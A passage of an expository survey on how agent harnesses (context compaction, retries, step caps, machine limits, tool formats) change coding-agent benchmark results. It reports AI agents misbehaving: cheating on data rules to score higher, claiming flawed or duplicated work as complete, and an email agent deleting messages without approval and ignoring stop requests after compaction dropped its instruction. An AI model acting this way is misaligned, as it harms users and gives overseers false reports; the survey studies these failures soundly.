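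Rerun noise is a bigger problem for a team that cares about only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a model that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and language model 52 times. A typical pairing's scores varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from each other. Comparisons using three runs of each pairing favored the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

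### Other comparisons with small differences

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. They ran each combination only once, so variation between runs could alone account for a gap of that size. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40, although part of that may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens.

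There is also little evidence that models perform better on average in their own vendor's harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this on 80 private tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training, with two runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in a vendor-neutral one (interval −10.0 to +7.5), while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (interval −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equivalent.

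The near-zero average for Opus 4.8 combines two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from company codebases and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and the 80 tasks deliberately include many on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, the average would mislead a team that maintains a company codebase.

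METR, an organization that measures the capabilities of AI agents, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default harnesses in February 2026. It compared their time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes half the time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recomputed the result on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain loop called ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the data favor neither harness. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5% of them, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

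Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score. The two results are compatible because a harness effect depends on which harness is used for comparison, and CORE-Agent may have suited Opus 4.5 worse than ReAct did. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user.

The largest grid of this kind comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, who repaired the SWE-bench Pro tasks and ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 that remained. Scores for GLM-5.3 varied by 0.9 points across the harnesses and those for Kimi K3 by 1.7. The third model, Inkling, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in a harness called Pi. Dan and colleagues then split the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed) by source:

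| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Remainder, including run-to-run chance | 65.0% |

The harness's share is only 0.29%, even though average scores in the three harnesses were 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%, a spread of three percentage points. Shares of this kind are small because the result of any single attempt depends mostly on chance and the difficulty of the task. It is more informative to compare the harness's share with the model's, which is about nine times larger. Most of the model's share comes from Inkling, which averaged 88.5%, while the other two models averaged 96% to 97%. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a harness to improve them.

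### The case that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar capability, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model (their "Binding Constraint Thesis").

Every score depends on both the model and the harness, but leaderboards usually credit the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

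The harness should matter so much because a model sees only the text that the harness gives it, remembers nothing between calls, and learns about its mistakes only if the harness returns them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness is responsible for whether the agent keeps moving toward its goal, how quickly relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass between an error and its correction. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on their account it can't make up for missing feedback.

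That is true of a harness with no feedback at all, but it doesn't follow that real harnesses differ much. A bare command line already returns error messages, and mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, matched Claude Code on average in Liu and Han's tests. Zhang and colleagues also note that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved. This shows developers expect the added complexity to help, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain.

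The empirical premise is that scores vary at least as much across harnesses as across models. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the total variance splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M[E_H B] + Var_H[E_M B] + interaction.

The first part is the variance among models, each averaged over all harnesses. The second is the variance among harnesses, each averaged over all models. The third, the interaction, is the variance specific to particular pairings of model and harness. The thesis is that the second and third parts together are larger than the first.

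Zhang and colleagues also state what would prove them wrong. Someone would run several comparable models in several harnesses on long tasks, then compute the variance across models within each harness and the variance across harnesses within each model. If the average of the first is larger than the average of the second, the thesis fails for those tasks. They ran such a grid themselves on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per cell:

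| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance is 18.5 squared points across harnesses and 2.4 across models, a ratio of 7.8. The ranking of two models reversed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons.

If reruns flip 13% of tasks, as on Liu and Han's hard set, then a score averaged over two runs of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Three equally good models would then show a variance of about 2.2 within a harness by chance alone. The observed variance of 2.4 is barely higher, so these models were effectively tied. This is unsurprising, since Zhang and colleagues picked them for their closeness on a leaderboard. Dividing by such a small variance makes almost any harness effect look dominant. The reversals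 are also weak evidence, because tied models would produce four or five of them in nine comparisons by chance.

The variance across harnesses is well above noise, so the harness effect is real, but its size depends on which harnesses the experimenters chose. The minimal harness had no retries, no verification and no way to shorten its context, while the full one checked each step and could roll back to earlier states. Nobody has established how different two harnesses should be for a fair test, and Zhang and colleagues list this as an open question.

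Applying their test to the grid from Dan and colleagues gives the reverse result, with an average variance of 16.8 across models and 3.7 across harnesses. The thesis covers only models of comparable ability, and Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two, so this result doesn't clearly refute it. Without Inkling, the figures are about 0.5 and 0.4, so neither the choice of model nor the choice of harness matters much. Liu and Han's models also ranged too widely in ability to settle the question.

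So the evidence doesn't support the general thesis for mature harnesses, though it may hold when some harnesses lack basic features. The recommendation to disclose the harness doesn't depend on the thesis, because a 9-point loss for one model in one popular product is enough to justify it.

### Why some swaps matter and others don't

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare different models and harnesses under different conditions. Weaker models can benefit more from a harness. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had each agent build the same web service ten times with an extra layer of API specifications, examples and automatic checks, and ten times without it. A build succeeded only if it passed all 178 acceptance tests. The cheap model GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the layer and 10 of 10 with it. The stronger GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all 10 either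 way, so the layer only made its runs about seven times more expensive.

Ten runs are enough here because the effect is so large. If the layer made no difference, a split as uneven as 3 and 10 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. However, the result comes from only one task, and the layer gave the model information as well as feedback. With the layer, GPT-6 Luna was as reliable as GPT-6 Sol working alone and cost two-thirds as much ($0.27 against $0.41 per run).

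*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a blog analysis of 13 models tested by the company Ramp, found that models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose fewer points when they moved from their own harness to a generic one. The trend has borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and explains about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although the two have nearly the same index score.

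Tight limits also make harness effects larger. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave an agent a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 of 169. A model with a far larger window would run out of context much less often.

Some large gaps have little to do with the agent. OpenClaw's score, for example, jumped mainly because a fuller adapter eliminated unusable patches. Chance also affects single runs, so the widest gap in a big table is probably inflated. In Liu and Han's first round, the largest gap between harnesses on the hard tasks was five tasks, with the model HY4-Preview. In the second round, all three harnesses solved 24 with that model.

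### Equal pass rates with different harm rates

Changing the harness can change how an agent fails even when the pass rate stays the same. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each solved 25 of 50 tasks with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus. They classified six of the OpenHands-SDK failures, and none of OpenCode's, as plausible but wrong solutions that the agent had accepted as finished. Someone who merges an agent's code without review would therefore receive six more bad changes with OpenHands-SDK, despite the equal pass rates.

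A high score can come from breaking the rules. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, for instance by training on the labeled evaluation file. The seven highest-scoring runs were all among those ten.

Harm is also harder to bound than failure because it is rarer. If an agent completes n tasks without a harmful action, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 3/n. An agent with no harmful actions in 445 tasks could therefore still have a harm rate of almost 0.7%.

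Most comparisons of pass rates in this literature run agents in disposable containers, where a destructive command does no lasting damage. Arjmandi also switched off the vendors' approval and sandboxing layers so that every agent worked under the same constraints. This makes the test of coding ability fairer, but it removes the parts of a harness most likely to prevent harm.

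## Context handling, retries, stopping rules and machine limits

Comparing two complete harnesses can't show which part caused a difference in their results. Some parts are easier to test separately because each is a limit or a rule for what happens when a limit is reached. These parts determine how much history the model sees, how often the harness retries, how long the agent may work and how much memory it gets.

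### How a harness shortens a long history

Files and test logs can fill the context window before a task is done, and a harness that can't shorten the history must then end the run.

The usual remedies are to drop old tool results, summarize older history, and keep the most recent turns as they are. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, combined all three in a harness that works as follows on each turn:

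1. It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the latest turns word for word. The latest turns get up to 30% of the usable window, and at least two always stay.
2. Once the history fills 60% of the window, the harness replaces long tool results in the middle with short stubs. It saves the originals in case the model asks for them.
3. If the history still fills more than 85%, the harness asks the same model, in a separate call, to fold the oldest part of the middle into a running summary.

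Dropping an old test log frees a lot of space and loses little, since the agent can usually run the tests again. But the agent may waste turns recovering a detail that was dropped, or fail to detect that it is missing. Keeping recent turns lets the agent finish its current step, but the original request is lost if nothing else is kept. A summary can preserve the goal and the plan over many hours of work. However, the model writes the summary, and anything it leaves out is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere.

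Once the prompt reached half the context window, Lewis's harness removed only the middle of older tool results and left the newest four whole. The length limit for an older result halved each time its age doubled. In one run, the harness cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

### Pass rates with tight and wide windows

Fan and colleagues tested four open models, three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they compared five context strategies at four window sizes. They also added two settings for each model and benchmark, one without the harness's planning feature and one with a bare command line instead of the tool set, for a total of 176 settings. The table shows the average gain, in points, of the four strategies that shorten the history over the one that does not.

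| Context window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | +35.7 | +9.5 |
| 64,000 | +15.9 | +7.5 |
| 96,000 | +5.5 | +4.8 |
| 128,000 | +2.7 | +2.8 |

Without context shortening, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. No runs overflowed with any of the four shortening strategies. Shortening helped less with larger windows, where fewer runs had overflowed without it, so most of the gain probably came from letting runs finish.

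The choice among the four strategies mattered much less. Saving dropped results for later retrieval beat plain dropping in 15 of 32 comparisons and lost in 14, and the models rarely retrieved anything. The three-step combination had the lowest average cost at every window size. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) had already found that agents that dropped old tool results solved about as many SWE-bench tasks as agents that used model-written summaries, and cost half as much to run as agents that kept the full history.

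Lewis's results show the same dependence on window size. The rise from 43 to 72 solved tasks was at a window of 20,480 tokens. At 43,008 tokens, the number solved rose from 76 to 87, and at 262,144 tokens the two versions solved 102 and 101. Fewer than 1% of tasks hit the limit in the widest window. The control version stopped when the window filled, which makes the alternative look better than it would against most commercial harnesses, since they compact the history instead. Because his changes also targeted stalled work, the gain at the smallest window can't be attributed to shortening alone.

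Even with a large context window, the timing of a summary can affect an agent's score. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied the point at which OpenCode summarizes from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 (out of 1) at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6. A vendor that tested Haiku summaries only with Opus 4.6 would therefore have missed GPT-5.4's drop. All these figures are rough because they come from three papers with two runs each.

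Planning is another way to keep a long task on track. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, the model writes a plan and updates it, and the harness shows it the current version on every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the pass rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because far fewer of its runs ended before it had edited a file. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30% and lowered pass rates by 2.0 and 0.4 points, though neither drop was significant. Most of the turns it saved were checks that the models would otherwise have made after the edit.

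### Instructions that disappear in a summary

What a summary leaves out may not be visible in pass rates. Salle and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the harness had asked the model to preserve constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the omissions didn't cause it.

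In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but made unapproved deletions in 30 sessions afterward. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75.

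The before-and-after comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of compaction, because the user also sent a message such as "continue" afterward, which may have encouraged the agent to act. Repeating the instruction in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues also built a tool that extracts such instructions and attaches them to the summary. It preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested.

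They modeled the experiment on an incident in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent the same kind of instruction. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages to stop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. The explanation that compaction caused the failure is Yue's own. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also told others she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed some.

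### What retries add to the pass rate

A harness can also check each attempt at a task and start over if it fails. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent and the checker is never wrong, the chance of success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.7 and three tries, this gives 1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, however. Suppose an agent always passes 60% of its tasks, never passes 20%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. Its single-try rate is still 0.70, but three tries give only

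0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^3) = 0.775,

and no number of retries can raise it above 0.80.

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones. When it accepts a wrong answer, the retries stop and the user receives that answer as finished work.

| Outcome, as a share of all tasks | One try | Three tries, every task at 70% | Three tries, mixed tasks |
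|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, perfect checker | 70.0% | 97.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct, imperfect checker | 70.0% | 90.8% | 75.6% |
| Wrong but accepted, imperfect checker | 6.0% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

In the mixed set, retries with the imperfect checker raise the share of correct answers by 5.6 points and the share of accepted wrong answers by 6.9 points. Most of the new errors come from tasks the agent can never solve, because each retry on those tasks produces another wrong answer that the checker may accept.

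Retries can also reduce the benefit of a better harness. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to improve a harness for predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. The new harness raised the single-try success rate by 25.1 points, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 tries rose by only 3 points. Most of the improvement came from tasks that the old harness already solved some of the time. An operator who already retries and can recognize a correct answer would therefore gain less from the new harness than the single-try scores suggest.

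### Retrying an action that may have gone through

Unlike restarting a coding task in a fresh container, repeating a payment can do damage. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a timed-out request may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without the agent being able to see it.

Suppose 10% of payment requests time out and half of those payments went through anyway. An agent that never retries pays 95% of the recipients. One that retries successfully after every timeout pays all of them, but pays 5% twice. Retrying therefore raises the completion rate from 95% to 100% and the harm rate from zero to 5%. Repeating a request to delete one named message has no further effect, but repeating "delete the ten oldest messages" removes ten more.

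A grader can miss a duplicate payment made after a misleading error. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents (2026)* describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. In both, the first payment went through but returned an error. In one run the agent checked its payments and moved on, and in the other it paid the same person again. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's requirements.

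*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested such faults in six simulated services that kept a ledger of every completed action. When the software layer between model and service automatically retried timeouts and server errors, the share of sessions in which each required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, but task success stayed near 100%. In a broader set of tests without automatic retries, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the sessions where they had duplicated an action. Li injected the faults deliberately, so duplicates would be much rarer in normal use.

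Checking before a retry prevents duplicates if the first action is already visible. The six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions that had succeeded before the timeout, but 56% of those still in progress. A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the service recognize a repeat and ignore it. Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. A protective layer in the harness can increase duplicates. When one such layer sent GPT-6 Sol a notice that the layer would check before any retry, the model asked a person for help less often and duplicated 71% of actions still in progress, up from 50%.

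### Step caps and loop detection

A cap on steps limits how long a hopeless run can continue, but it also fails runs that would have succeeded with more steps. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps per task. To catch loops, their harness sent the model a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ended the run after eight identical calls that all failed. Lewis's detector prompted the model to try something else after repeated failures or repeated reading without an edit.

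Loop-detection rules save money when an agent is stuck, but they can also trigger when an agent may have good reason to repeat itself, such as when it runs the same failing check eight times while waiting for a server to start. Neither study tested loop detection separately, so its effect on the pass rate is unknown.

### Memory, processors and time

Limits on the machine that runs the agent's commands can also cause tasks to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The company's system killed any container that exceeded the task's recommended memory and processor allowance, even briefly.

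Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six resource configurations, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resource ceiling | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate from the strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes without clearly raising the score, because most of the rescued runs failed anyway. Beyond that, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were also helping agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, for example, some models first installed a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container ran out of memory before they had written any code. Other models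 wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory.

The effect of machine limits depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match. Terminal-Bench (2026) found during its revision to version 2.1 that eight of its 89 tasks had budgets too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.

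Time limits can also affect pass rates, because a run's length depends partly on how fast the model's servers respond. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but didn't measure the effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, a limit chosen after calibration runs with ample resources. Leading models rarely or never reach it, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does.

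### Whether runs reach the limit

A change to a limit is harmless if no run would reach either the old or the new value. If 2% of runs hit a step cap, raising the cap can change at most 2% of outcomes, apart from rerun noise, as long as the harness doesn't tell the model what the cap is. Lowering the cap affects every run that used more steps than the new value allows. To predict how many runs a lower limit would affect, an operator needs a log of each run's total steps and time and its peak memory and context use, because a count of runs stopped by the old limit leaves out those that finished between the two values.

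The context limit that matters is the point at which shortening starts, which may come well before the window is full. Reaching a limit doesn't always change the result. Some of Anthropic's runs, for example, were rescued and still failed. A change can therefore affect at most the share of runs that reach a limit, and only rerunning those tasks can measure the actual effect.

The share can also change while the settings stay the same. Yue's agent apparently never needed compaction on the small inbox, so its good record there was no evidence of how it would behave after losing an instruction.

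## The number, wording and format of tools

A change to the tool set can affect every run, unlike a time or memory limit, which affects only the runs that reach it. The harness usually sends the model its full list of tools with each call, and the model picks its next action from that list.

### How a tool call works and where it fails

For each tool, the harness adds a schema to the model's input that gives the tool's name, a description in plain words, and a list of arguments with their types. A refund tool might be named issue_refund, with the description "return money for an order" and two arguments, an order number and an amount. To call a tool, the model writes its name and fills in its arguments. The harness parses the call and checks it against the schema before running it.

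Errors can enter in four ways:

- The model picks the wrong tool, such as cancelling an order instead of refunding it.
- It picks the right tool but gives the wrong arguments, such as another customer's order number.
- It writes a call that the harness can't parse, or names a tool that doesn't exist.
- It misreads the result, for example by telling a customer that a "pending" refund has arrived.

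The harness always detects a call it can't parse, because it has nothing to run. The other errors can look like normal activity, so a log of tool errors will leave out many of them.

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each tool call is valid with probability v, independently of the others, all n calls are valid with probability v^n. At 99% validity per call, ten calls are all valid 90% of the time, and fifty calls 61% of the time. At 97%, the figures are 74% and 22%.

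A model can recover from an invalid call by trying again after an error message. If it corrects a share r of its invalid calls, the chance of getting past each step rises to v + (1 − v)r. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, measured retries by the small model Qwen3-4B in a simulated web shop. Half were valid when it wrote text commands, and 77% when it used the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to publish tools that any compatible harness can load. At 97% validity, those recovery rates would raise the chance of getting through ten calls from 74% to 86% and 93% respectively, so better recovery can improve reliability as much as a lower error rate can.

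### Whether extra tools make an agent less reliable

Extra tools take up room in the context window and give the model more chances to pick the wrong one, especially when two tools do nearly the same thing. To isolate the effect of extra tools, an experiment would add irrelevant or overlapping ones and change nothing else. The closest experiments either changed something else as well or added only one tool.

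In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed six-step job on a GitHub repository, including creating a branch and opening a pull request. They tested five harnesses with GitHub's MCP server, which provides 44 tools, and with only the harnesses' usual tools and GitHub's command-line program. A script then checked the repository. Agents finished the job in 16 of 19 runs with the 44 tools and in 16 of 19 without them. In a second set of runs, they finished it in 25 of 29 either way.

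The tie disappears when the smallest model is excluded. The other models finished 23 of 29 runs with MCP and 27 of 28 without it. But this difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.1), and Alier Forment and colleagues chose the split after seeing the results. Four of the six MCP failures came from the qwen-code harness running GLM-5.2. The agents in the MCP runs also had no login for the command-line program, so the test changed how agents reached GitHub as well as the length of the tool list.

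In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a superfluous tool. They gave a shell-only agent a scratchpad tool that only records the model's notes. Three models each attempted 65 GitHub issues ten times. The probability of nine successes in nine attempts fell by 0.3 points for Qwen3Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 1.7 points for Kimi K2.5. The largest drop is equivalent to about one task in 65, so chance could explain all three. A useful addition can also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a search subagent that added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro.

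Loading tools on demand lets an agent keep a large catalog without sending every schema with each request. The Hermes harness sent seven schemas per request, including one for a tool that looks up other tools and one for a tool that runs them by name. Four other harnesses sent all 44 GitHub schemas every time. The median completed run used 70,836 input tokens in Hermes and 216,986 in the others. However, Hermes also used relatively few input tokens when no MCP server was attached, so on-demand loading may not explain much of the gap. Hermes finished all four of its MCP runs and the others finished 12 of 15, which is too few runs to compare reliability. On-demand loading also requires the model to search for a tool before calling it, and the model can't call a tool that the search fails to find.

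These experiments don't show how many tools are too many. There is better evidence that a long list raises costs than that it reduces accuracy, because the harness resends every tool's description on each turn.

### Vercel's five test queries

A widely repeated example used to argue for fewer tools is d0, an internal agent at the software company Vercel that answers employees' questions about company data. Vercel replaced most of the agent's specialized tools with general command-line access, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence, describing it as a cut from 15 tools to 2, but don't give the number of tests. Qu's original article, *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, reports that Vercel used five representative queries. The old agent therefore got four right and the new one got five.

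One extra success is no evidence of a difference. McNemar's test on a single changed result gives p = 1, and an agent with a true success rate of only 55% would still get five out of five about one time in twenty. Vercel also removed much of the agent's prompt engineering and context handling, so the number of tools wasn't the only change. The original number of tools is also uncertain, since Qu gives 17 and ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) gives 18. The reported reductions of 37% in tokens and 42% in steps are more plausible than the accuracy gain, but they come from the same five queries.

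A later test by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust had more mixed results. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* concludes that database queries are still the most direct method for structured data and use fewer tokens than bash, the standard command-line shell. Bash was more useful for exploring files and checking answers. The testers also had to correct five ambiguous or wrong expected answers in their benchmark. In a test of five queries, one such mistake would have been enough to produce Vercel's earlier result.

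### The same actions in two formats

Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of format more cleanly than a comparison of whole products can. In each environment, they gave the model the same actions either as MCP tools or as text commands. The software checked and ran the actions in the same way for both formats, although the feedback to the model was also worded differently. They tested six models in three simulated environments, including household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the models.

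| Model | ALFWorld, commands | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, commands | WebShop, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Across 18 combinations of model and environment, models scored higher with MCP in 8 and lower in 10. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, losing 36.6 points with MCP in one environment, though it gained 4.9 in another. No other gap was larger than 10.5 points. Neither format is generally better, and a team can't predict the effect on its own agent from the results of a different model.

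The format also affected how calls failed and which actions were chosen. In WebShop, all six models had fewer failed attempts with MCP, and the remaining failures tended to be well-formed calls that asked for an unavailable action or failed during execution. Qwen3-14B also chose differently among valid actions, clicking more and searching less. Shi and colleagues report that 94.3% of paired runs diverged at some point, but this is weak evidence about format because runs of an unchanged agent usually diverge early as well.

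They also tested a repair method in which the model first commits to an action and then writes the call. If the call fails, the harness asks for a corrected version but doesn't let the model change the action. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.8 to 9.0 points higher with this method in all six settings, which suggests that some failed tasks had only a formatting problem. However, part of the gain could come from asking for the action separately, which may help the model choose.

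Neither MCP nor command-line tools consistently used fewer input tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues had 13 cases in which the same model and harness finished the job with both formats. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. The choice of harness mattered more. With no MCP server attached, a completed run used a median of 14,660 input tokens in the minimal harness pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the mix of models differed.

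One of their early results shows how a faulty tool connection can be mistaken for a weak agent. GitHub rejected every MCP call in one configuration because of a mistake in a settings file. The log showed a partly finished job at an ordinary cost and no error. Only the agent's closing message indicated the cause. After the researchers fixed the setting, the same configuration finished the job three times out of three. In an operating record, the original run would have counted as the agent's failure.

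### Edit formats

The largest format effect comes from the way an agent edits files. Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, compared three formats in his own open-source harness:

- In the patch format that Codex uses, the model writes its changes under strict layout rules.
- In the replace format that Claude Code uses, the model copies the old text exactly and supplies the new text.
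- In Bölük's "hashline" format, the harness marks each line with a short code computed from its content, and the model refers to lines by those codes.

Sixteen models tried to undo small bugs that Bölük had inserted into files from React, a web library. There were 180 tasks, each run three times. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of them with patches and 68.3% with hashline. Patches failed to apply 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Bölük suspects that OpenAI's servers bias the output of its Codex models toward the patch format, which is unfamiliar to other models.

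The jump to 68.3% overstates what most operators could gain. Its baseline is the patch format, which was the worst choice for nearly every model, while many harnesses already use replace. Hashline matched or beat replace for most models, but the gains were much smaller than those over patch. Gemini 3 Flash gained 5.0 points, for example. The tasks are also almost all small edits, and grading compares the result with the original file, so a different but correct fix may fail. On a longer job, editing is only one of many things that can go wrong. The test still shows that a model can understand a bug and fail because it can't express the fix in the required format.

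### Specialized tools or a bare shell

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, with the first evidence that the design of an agent's tools affects its score. The agent scored 10.7 points higher on SWE-bench with purpose-built file tools than with a plain shell. Some newer models do equally well without such tools.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the normal tools of Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) with a single tool that runs code. They ran each of 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times. The table compares this setup with either the normal tools or a shell with basic tools for reading and searching files, whichever was cheaper.

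| Agent and tasks | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex, computation | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Codex, SWE-bench | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is significant. Codex saved money on SWE-bench by combining several operations in one script and printing less output. Claude Code had to write a script for every file edit, which lengthened its replies, and it spent more on tasks it never solved. On the tasks every setup usually solved, it cost only 4.1% more. Yang and colleagues could forbid Codex's editing tool only in the prompt, so the Codex results depend on the model following that instruction. Fewer than 1% of its recorded tool calls broke the rule.

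Fan and colleagues found much larger effects with other models. They built a harness to test components separately and used it to compare predefined tools for reading, searching and editing files with a version that had only bash for this work.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
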